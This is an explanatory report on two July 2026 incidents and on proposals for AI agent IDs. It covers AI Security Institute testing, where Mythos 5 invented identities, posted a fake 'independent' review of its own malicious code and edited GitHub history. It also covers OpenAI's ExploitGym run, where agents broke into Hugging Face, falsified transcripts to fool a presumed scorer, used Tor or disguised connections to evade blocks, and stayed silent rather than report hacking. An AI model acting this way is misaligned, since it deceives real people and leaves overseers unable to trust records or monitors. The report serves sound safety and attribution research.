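An outside developer tested some of the agent's code in a secure environment and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this from one account, then used a second account to say that it had reviewed the code and found no malware. It then used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a diagram of the exchange from the institute's technical report. According to the diagram's summary of the agent's reasoning, the agent would post the endorsement a few minutes after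 the denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

The agent also edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless, and considered returning under a new identity. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the agent claimed the malware had got into the code by accident. A maintainer refused the change. The agent was still pressing for approval when it used up its token allowance and the run ended.

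The second account was a small Sybil attack, in which one participant posed as two. Labeling each account "AI" would not have exposed it, because two AI reviewers can be independent of each other. The maintainers would have needed an identifier showing that the same agent, or at least the same operator, was behind both. In this case, they didn't need to know who had written the code, because the outside developer had checked what it did.

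### What the concealment was for

The institute says that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task, and that nobody instructed it to deceive. The agent invented the names itself, whereas in GPT-4's exchange with the TaskRabbit worker, the testers had supplied the name Mary Brown.

Hiding that it was an AI was probably the less important part of the agent's deception. The maintainers might have accepted a useful fix from an agent that openly said what it was, but they would not have accepted this change under any honest description. The run resembles the forbidden route in the earlier worked example, where an agent does better in disguise.

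The agent deceived only outsiders. The institute says no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, and the agent wrote its reasoning in a transcript the testers could examine. It edited activity on GitHub, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face break-in the same month altered their own records. This looks much more like hiding to finish a task than hiding from the people in charge.

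It is harder to say whether the agent hid only because openness would have put it at a disadvantage, because the institute ran no version of the test in which the maintainers would have accepted the code from anyone. However, the second account endorsed the code only after somebody had exposed the malware and the first account needed support, and the reasoning summary includes a purpose for that timing. For a single incident, this is fairly good evidence that the agent was adapting its identities to the obstacle it faced.

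Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, prefers a simpler explanation. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Human attackers often use false identities, so an agent playing an attacker may do the same. This explanation is compatible with the institute's, since playing the role and finishing the task called for the same behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing methods their operators hadn't authorised when those methods looked useful.

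### Did the agent think the people were real?

An agent that believes it is fooling characters in an exercise is less alarming than one that knowingly fools real people. In August the institute couldn't say which kind of agent this was. In October its researchers published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Mythos 5 had called the maintainers "personas" and stated that they were simulated.

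Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for doubting that the maintainer was real. When the researchers asked it about this, 90% of its answers cited a file in the project that gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. It took the file as a sign that the maintainer, who was human, was an AI or a planted target, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the whole environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

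The researchers then tested how much the belief mattered. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary so that they can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and edited it in up to 16 places to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person. They then let the agent continue with a simulated internet, so nobody was at risk.

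With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers stopped to ask it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Bot Mutiny reports the results of Anthropic's own replays of the transcript. When the replays started from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the agent's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. When the replays started from the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2% of them, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the attack had built up a kind of "momentum".

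Information about real people made a large difference in one of Anthropic's experiments but almost none in the institute's, probably because of timing. Anthropic's large effect appeared only before the attack was under way, whereas the institute's replays began when the agent was already about to submit the malware. By that later stage, facts about the target did little, while a direct order not to attack still worked most of the time.

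The agent's belief also seems to have resulted from its own actions. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it the same questions after each step of the attack, it became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, though it was learning nothing that supported this. In 18 of 25 runs, another model judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they say their evidence about the cause is indirect.

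If they are right, a transcript is less reliable evidence of motive than it seems. An investigator who read only the agent's stated reasons could conclude that it was playing a harmless game. Stated reasons can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident because the reasoning made the actions look justified.

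The quoted remark about timing the endorsement is also limited as evidence because it comes from a smaller model's summary of the reasoning. At one point the summariser appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it wouldn't help with social engineering. According to The Record, the institute took this as evidence that the underlying reasoning was deceptive. That evidence is weak, since similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, when the institute reran the scenario.

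### The traffic that exposed the agent

The institute discovered the agent's activity because the agent used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that this looked strange because the agents already had ordinary internet access and no obvious need for an anonymity network. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

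Tor hides the origin of traffic from the site that receives it, but whoever runs the network where the traffic starts can usually see that someone is using Tor. Using it therefore made the agent harder for GitHub to identify but easier for the agent's operator to notice.

General security monitoring might not catch a similar case. It raised the alert three days after the unsanctioned behaviour started on 25 July, and the institute had no monitor built to follow the evaluation as it ran. An agent that had opened its accounts over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

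The alert also revealed little beyond which system was using Tor. To find out what the agents had done, the institute reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. It then told GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. The clean-up included suspending the account, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Attribution worked here because the operator had the transcripts and chose to come forward, whereas a criminal operator with the same information would have kept quiet.

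### One account, several agents

Several agents also came to share one identity. The institute ran its agents in separate sessions that were supposed to be independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left there. Later agents found and used these.

The Record reports that agents shared login details, and that one wrote rules for the others in a shared GitHub project, advising them not to exhaust their common request limit and asking them to post any solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions may also have begun with material from another agent. According to Risky Bulletin, Sol probably found what a Mythos 5 agent had left, in which case one company's model influenced the behaviour of another's.

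This means an account doesn't reliably show which agent did something. Suppose one agent opens an account on Saturday and a second uses it on Monday to send malware. GitHub sees a single user with a two-day history. Blocking the account temporarily stops both agents, but it doesn't show GitHub how many agents used the account or which one sent the malware. The second agent would also inherit any good reputation or blame the first had earned.

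A cryptographic credential wouldn't prevent this by itself, because an agent that can pass on a password may also be able to pass on a signing key. An operator could reduce the risk by keeping its keys where agents can't read them.

Sharing accounts did much less damage to "thin" identity, the link to a human who can answer for an action. All the agents belonged to the institute, so the institute was responsible whichever agent had used an account. With records of the model calls, it could also work out afterwards which session had acted. If agents from different operators shared accounts, GitHub would also lose the link to a responsible party, and each operator could plausibly blame the others.

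### How much the test itself explains

The institute accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake. The most serious run had the mistake, and Anthropic judged that it made success by permitted means very difficult or impossible.

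An impossible task encourages an agent to try something else, but that doesn't fully explain why the agent invented people. The institute says that in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

The lack of an explicit prohibition probably mattered more. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The institute hadn't thought it needed to forbid social engineering for models whose developers had trained them to behave well. In the later experiment, an order not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, even at a late stage, which suggests that a clear instruction would have helped a lot. Mythos 5 attacked anyway in the other three runs, so an instruction isn't a reliable safeguard.

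Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising in agents with open internet access and their safety filters turned off. That is a fair comment on the hacking but less convincing about the false reviewer, because turning off a filter that blocks misuse doesn't give an agent a reason to impersonate a second person.

OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 actions, said that the conditions of the institute's tests didn't reflect ordinary use. Anthropic first called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incident partly to its model's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to state what is out of bounds, check that each challenge is solvable, and monitor runs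 as they happen.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the invented identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen the model use this kind of social engineering on real people. It also said the safeguards on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

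### Would other models do it?

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models through them several times each. Every run began with a summary of failed attempts, as had happened in the real incident. The researchers tracked five stages, which included creating a fake identity and ended with trying to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

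| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason stated when a run stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
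| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Some models invented identities more often than the last stage suggests. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver the code. It often ran out of room in its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, and might otherwise have gone further.

One practical barrier was getting an identity at all. In one run that stopped short, Mythos 5 wrote that it could obtain neither a working email account nor a GitHub account. Sign-up checks, rather than concern for the targets, had held it back. This is encouraging for websites that verify new users, but it also suggests the model would go further where accounts are easier to get.

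Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, and the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. The institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. They mentioned the possibility of a test in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may therefore have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet.

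The institute has also scanned about 40,000 older evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour, and has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. It planned from the start to have the incident reviewed by METR, the nonprofit that ran GPT-4's TaskRabbit test under its earlier name, ARC Evals. In August the institute and METR had not settled the scope of the review, but by October the institute was giving METR access to the transcripts. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, but for an investigation of other incidents. So far, the detailed analyses of the July incident come from the institute and the company that built the model, and both have a stake in how people interpret it.

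## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, where agents altered their own records

About two weeks before the AI Security Institute's agents went out of bounds, a much larger group of agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, some of them found ways to leave messages where other agents would see them.

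Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written and done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they count about 1,200 agents that used the main message board and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

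Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test had no automated check on how agents got their flags. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. Much of what they did over the next few days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this nonexistent check. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it.

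### What the agents changed

At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think this is an underestimate, because looser criteria that also covered some other ways of cheating the scorer gave about 50%. About 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of roughly 1,300, contained falsified entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

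All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. They found no subtler falsification, and no agents that had falsified many entries in pursuit of a larger aim, though they looked for both. They couldn't rule out having missed some, since a good forgery would be hard to notice.

Many agents also wanted to remove existing entries from the record. Agents that had seen their flag too early believed that the record of this would disqualify them, however convincing their later work looked, and they called this being "poisoned". Some poisoned agents edited or deleted log files they could reach, though they usually realised that the real record was somewhere else. The investigators found no case of an agent deleting or rewriting an earlier entry in its actual transcript.

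That finding covers the period up to 13 July. Agents gained much more access to OpenAI's own systems over the next six days, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out a successful deletion during that time.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors read a different copy. Even if they do, some agents put false lines into a record that outside investigators later relied on. Anyone who uses a transcript to establish what an agent did would need to check it against a record the agent couldn't access.

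The agents didn't alter their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read that too. As a result, the transcripts often contain both the tampering and an open admission of it. One agent that was planning a false log wrote, "Our fake could be detailed enough." Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents left their reasoning alone. One of their suggestions is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it.

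### Whom the agents were hiding from

In every case where investigators could read an agent's reasons for tampering with its transcript, the agent was trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. No human had told the agents to conceal anything. Under their instructions, they had to use the specified weakness and would fail if they did anything else.

The concealment also seems to have depended on what the agents thought they would lose by being honest. Poisoned agents had the most to lose from an accurate record, and they were often the ones keen to rewrite it. Agents also concentrated on the parts of the transcript they expected the scorer to read. This isn't a controlled comparison, because nobody ran the same agents after telling them that no scorer would check the transcript. But it is much better evidence of concealment for gain than a model that keeps up a false persona with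 nothing at stake.

The agents were trying to fool a scorer, which is only partly reassuring. OpenAI runs these tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need, so an agent that fools the scorer also misleads the people who read the scores. But an agent that thinks only about an automated grader may leave plenty of evidence for a human to find, as these agents did in their reasoning. This advantage will shrink as companies use automated monitors for more of the reading, because a false entry written for a scorer might also fool a monitor.

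Besides trying to disguise their transcripts, the agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face sometimes rejected them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. One agent that kept getting blocked decided to try connections that might appear to come from home addresses. The agent thought of this disguise itself, whereas Perplexity's staff decided how Comet presented itself to Amazon. But Wijk and colleagues describe these attempts as fairly short-sighted, aimed at whatever was blocking the agent's next step.

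The investigators found a few fairly weak signs of deception aimed at people. To fool outsiders, agents attached bland, false descriptions to malicious files, and one requested access to a dataset through a stolen account that looked well established, which made approval more likely. Another agent considered keeping a method off the message board, apparently in case heavy use by other agents led somebody to fix the weakness. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from people at OpenAI, though they warn that their scans could have missed stronger examples.

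Agents also kept quiet about one another. The investigators found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, but found none that did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to reach anybody, though they didn't look for one. They may not have intended to deceive anyone, but their silence left OpenAI as uninformed as deception would have.

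OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents that refused to take part and "walked away" from the group. One wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. By contrast, Mythos 5 emailed real developers under an invented human identity later that month.

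Refusals were rare, though. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds but carried on. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

Little evidence suggests that the agents hid to stay switched on. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, because they thought the results would help the others. Most of them were poisoned or nearly out of budget, so they believed they had little to lose. This fits Bostrom's point that an agent with many copies may have less reason to preserve any one of them.

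### Names on the message board

The agents were much more open with one another. Each usually kept a single name for its posts, often based on its task. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and deliberately chose a similar but distinct name. The investigators give this name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of it removed. The first agent sent its notes to the second so that the second could take over the research.

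PHASEONE[big] became one of the main organisers, sending about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts of the work on, and of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. More than 15% of the assignments it sent concerned ways to manipulate transcripts, so a named agent was openly directing others to falsify records.

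A lasting name helped agents work together. It told others where to send the answer to an agent's question, and whom to consult before interfering with a job an agent had claimed. Agents gave newcomers notes and tools almost immediately, and the investigators noticed no free-riding, although Friedman and Resnick's model predicts that agents will distrust newcomers when new names are easy to create. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the agents had the same goal, so hardly any had a reason to cheat and come back under another name.

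The arrangement broke down when agents could no longer trust the names on messages. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Another noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. In a little over two hours, 19 of them published keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agent behind the first signed message mainly wanted others to be able to check who was giving orders such as "hold" and "go".

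The scheme had the same weakness as Web Bot Auth because only the agent's own claim connected a key to a name. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature. Few agents had adopted the scheme by the end of that day, and activity on the board had already fallen considerably by then.

Still, these agents created credentials for themselves, though no person had asked them to, because mistaken identity was interfering with their work. They altered their records because an accurate transcript seemed likely to hurt their scores. Neither choice suggests that they generally prefer to be identified or to stay anonymous.

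The agents' names later helped the investigators. Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable agent behind six more. They could do this because OpenAI had kept both the messages and the transcripts, neither of which Hugging Face had.

### Two investigations of the same attack

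Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but the two companies took another week to connect the attack with OpenAI's test.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff link suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in, and the company locks them out | The test continues |
| 16 July | Announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | |
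| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced some of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

By the time Hugging Face announced the attack, it had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It could reconstruct what the attacker had done but could not identify the model responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggests either a hosted model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. In fact, most of the agents ran on an unreleased model inside the company that built it.

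Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is how OpenAI learned of its role. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Neither company had known until then that there was anything to compare, but they connected the two cases within a day of comparing notes.

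This should have been an easy case for attribution. OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, so the model calls, transcripts and message board were all on systems it controlled. But someone has to read the logs to identify an agent, and warnings inside OpenAI didn't reach the right people. One team had noticed agents using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp that board's significance. OpenAI's monitors for reading models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

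OpenAI also had a strong reason to call Hugging Face, since it wanted the stolen credentials cancelled. Without that call, Hugging Face might still be looking for the attacker. Chocron and colleagues propose connecting victims with the agent's provider by planting distinctive signals in content that the agent reads.

Knowing who was responsible also changed how Hugging Face described the break-in. The company had reported it to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker. Five days after the announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

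### How far the evidence goes

The test pushed agents towards cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted route. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. It later found in an experiment that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Agents doing ordinary work would therefore probably tamper with their records much less often.

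The transcripts aren't a random sample either. OpenAI selected them by searching for signs of the message board or the intrusion, so the 20% and 7% figures describe agents involved in the incident, not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, most of which never joined the board. An agent on the board could pick up ready-made tools for falsifying its transcript, which an isolated agent would have had to invent. Many transcripts were also missing small stretches of activity, and some may have ended early.

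A more awkward problem is that AI agents did most of the analysis. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often millions of tokens each, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary of a malicious change that had a false description didn't make clear that the change was malicious. They saw no specific case of it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

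An early scan for deception missed the falsified entries, and the investigators learned of them only on their third visit to OpenAI. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans relies on similar scans. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which makes the finding more believable, but they also used AI to search the transcripts, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They took no payment, and they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their editing decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Even so, most of the unflattering detail about altered transcripts comes from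 their report, which OpenAI let them publish.

### Counts of other incidents

METR also keeps a wider list of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder dates the report to May 2026 and reports 44 incidents.

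METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). At least 25 of the 44 cases involved some of both. Concealment is therefore common among known cases of serious misbehaviour, but the list can't show how often agents misbehave, because METR included only cases where they did. METR's definition of deception also covers an agent that hides its actions without hiding that it is an AI.

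After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. This figure counts break-ins, whether or not the agent concealed anything. It was also incomplete, because the search, which Anthropic had delegated to AI agents, missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

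## Proposed IDs for AI agents

After Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, the two companies needed another week to work out whose agents they were. An ID on every request might have cut that to minutes, if the agents had shown it. Most proposals for agent IDs are designed for agents that cooperate, or at least have operators who do. Such IDs would be harder to rely on with an agent that benefits from staying unidentified.

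### What an ID would contain

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues describe an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string made up of a name for the system and a name for the particular instance. The attributes can be almost anything a counterparty might want to know. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with three: a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a record of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

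Sessions can branch and restart, so the paper proposes rules for when an instance gets a new ID. A session that a user reloads keeps its old ID, because its history still affects how it behaves. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor. If someone trains a model further, the resulting model gets a new system name that links to the original.

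An ID could also include a certificate from an outside auditor. Before sending sensitive data to someone else's agent, for example, a person might want assurance that nobody has hijacked the agent by prompt injection. The auditor would check the agent's history before issuing the certificate, but this would let the auditor see everything the agent had been doing.

An agent's certificate is only as reliable as the auditor that issues it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Agents with something to hide might likewise be the most eager to get a certificate from a lax auditor.

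Both that 2025 paper and the 2024 one suggest that a sub-agent's ID could link back to the agent that created it. If an agent split a harmful task among sub-agents so that no counterparty saw the whole, investigators could use the links to put the pieces together. But the links are easy to break. The 2024 paper acknowledges that a user can copy the text of an old session into a new one, which then has no recorded ancestor. An agent able to open sessions could presumably do the same. To catch this, the company running the system might have to compare a user's sessions for similarities, a step Chan and colleagues would reserve for high-stakes uses.

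Attackers could also steal IDs. Some designs would rely on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys, and would inherit their security weaknesses. A stolen ID is arguably worse than none, because it casts suspicion on an innocent user who may not know enough to challenge it. The 2024 paper therefore advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

### Why anyone would show one

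Chan and colleagues expect governments, online services and anyone else who deals with agents to want them to have IDs. Governments could require banks to obtain an ID before an agent moves a large sum. A website could let agents with IDs skip the CAPTCHA, or limit how many requests agents without them can make. Large companies could avoid dealing with agents that have no ID.

The paper's main precedent is HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol. No central authority enforced it, but it became normal after browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a missing certificate is obvious when a browser connects to a website, while a visitor without an agent ID may be an agent hiding one or just a person.

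The 2025 paper proposes *agent channels*, separate entrances for agents, partly to get round this problem. A site could require an ID from everything that used the channel and attract agents to it with faster access. Chan and colleagues warned that this might be urgent, because agents then struggled with pages designed for people and would need a separate entrance less once they improved. Comet and Muse now shop on ordinary pages, so sites have probably lost much of their chance to attract agents this way.

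Neither paper proposes requiring IDs everywhere. The 2024 paper singles out large financial transactions and services for contacting people, such as telephone networks and websites for hiring workers. The second category would have included GPT-4's exchange on TaskRabbit. Even in these settings, the paper proposes only slowing down agents without IDs, not shutting them out.

### A registry that knows who is responsible

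Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more specific design, which came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and industry in August 2026. It has five steps:

1. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to its *principal*, the person or company it acts for.
2. The agent receives a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*, a string that the registry can trace to the principal but that doesn't reveal who the principal is.
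3. The registry also holds an agent profile. This lists the model and other components behind the agent, its principal, what it has permission to do and who gave that permission.
4. A counterparty chooses how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular entries in the profile.
5. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow. If the agent causes harm, it discloses some or all of the data in response to a legal process.

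In identity systems generally, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same customer, so two shops can't combine their records. This protects privacy, but it weakens the defence against the forum spammer, because the second forum wouldn't recognise the identifier that the first had blocked. Only the registry could see that both forums were complaining about one agent, so it would have to collect complaints as well as names. Hadfield and colleagues don't assign it that role.

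In a hypothetical case, a small architecture firm registers its agent, proves its own identity to the registry and records that the agent may spend up to $100,000 on computing. The agent later asks a cloud company it has never used for $80,000 of computing time. The company wouldn't check a $20 order, but it asks for ID for this one. The agent supplies its identifier and lets the company query its spending authority. The registry confirms that the identifier is genuine and that the authority covers $80,000. The company accepts the payment and keeps a record of the check without learning the firm's name.

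In July, a charity discovers that the $80,000 came from its own bank account. It traces the payment to the cloud company, which has only the identifier. A court then orders the escrow holder to disclose the principal, and the charity's lawyers learn that it is the architecture firm.

Investigators don't yet know who was responsible. The firm may have ordered the theft, or the agent may have found the charity's password and used it without being told to. An attacker may have hijacked the agent, or copied its key and impersonated it from elsewhere. To tell these apart, they would need the provider's log and, ideally, a transcript. Still, the registry has narrowed the search to one firm, which is a lot more than Hugging Face had in July. A registry would add less at a bank, which already has to identify its customers.

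Hadfield and colleagues say that the scheme needs no new law or government body and could start with industry adopting existing and proposed standards. Arbel and colleagues are more pessimistic about voluntary schemes, for four reasons. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to check its ID. Deceptive agents will fool unsophisticated people with false credentials. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, want anonymity themselves, and others would rather not know who they are dealing with. In the example, a less scrupulous cloud company could have taken the $80,000 without asking any questions. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them, perhaps with joint liability for businesses that don't.

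### Who holds the key

An agent needs a signature from a private key to show that an ID is its own, and how much that signature proves depends on who can use the key.

An agent that holds the key can sign anything with it or pass it on, as the agents in the AI Security Institute's test did with their GitHub logins.

A provider or operator could keep an agent's key on a separate server and sign the agent's requests after checking them. The agent couldn't read or copy the key, but it could still make requests on behalf of another agent and have them signed as its own. One break-in could also expose the keys of thousands of agents. The server would need protection from the agents themselves, since some of OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems in July.

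A third option is to tie the key to particular hardware and software through *remote attestation*, a way for a computer to prove to a distant party what it is running. In a typical version:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip, which never reveals it.
2. As the machine starts, the chip records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that loads. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
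3. The party that wants proof, here the registry, sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number together. The fresh number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer.
5. The registry checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved software. If so, it accepts a signing key that only this software on this machine can use.

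A copy of the agent running elsewhere would have no access to that key. But attestation normally covers the software that was loaded, possibly including the model, and not what the agent reads afterwards. An agent that later falls for a prompt injection, or decides by itself to lie, is still running approved software. Attestation also depends on the chip, and researchers have found flaws in such hardware.

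| Who holds the key | Can the agent lend or copy it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Yes | A signature doesn't show which agent used the key |
| The provider or operator | No, but it can get others' requests signed | One break-in can expose many agents' keys |
| Attested hardware | Not without breaking the hardware | It proves what software is running, not whether the agent is honest |

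Companies have begun to sell products in this area. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform with optional hardware monitoring of an agent's identity, authority and access. Under any of the three arrangements, though, an agent that can reach the internet some other way can send an unsigned request.

### Protecting the record, and the state of the standards

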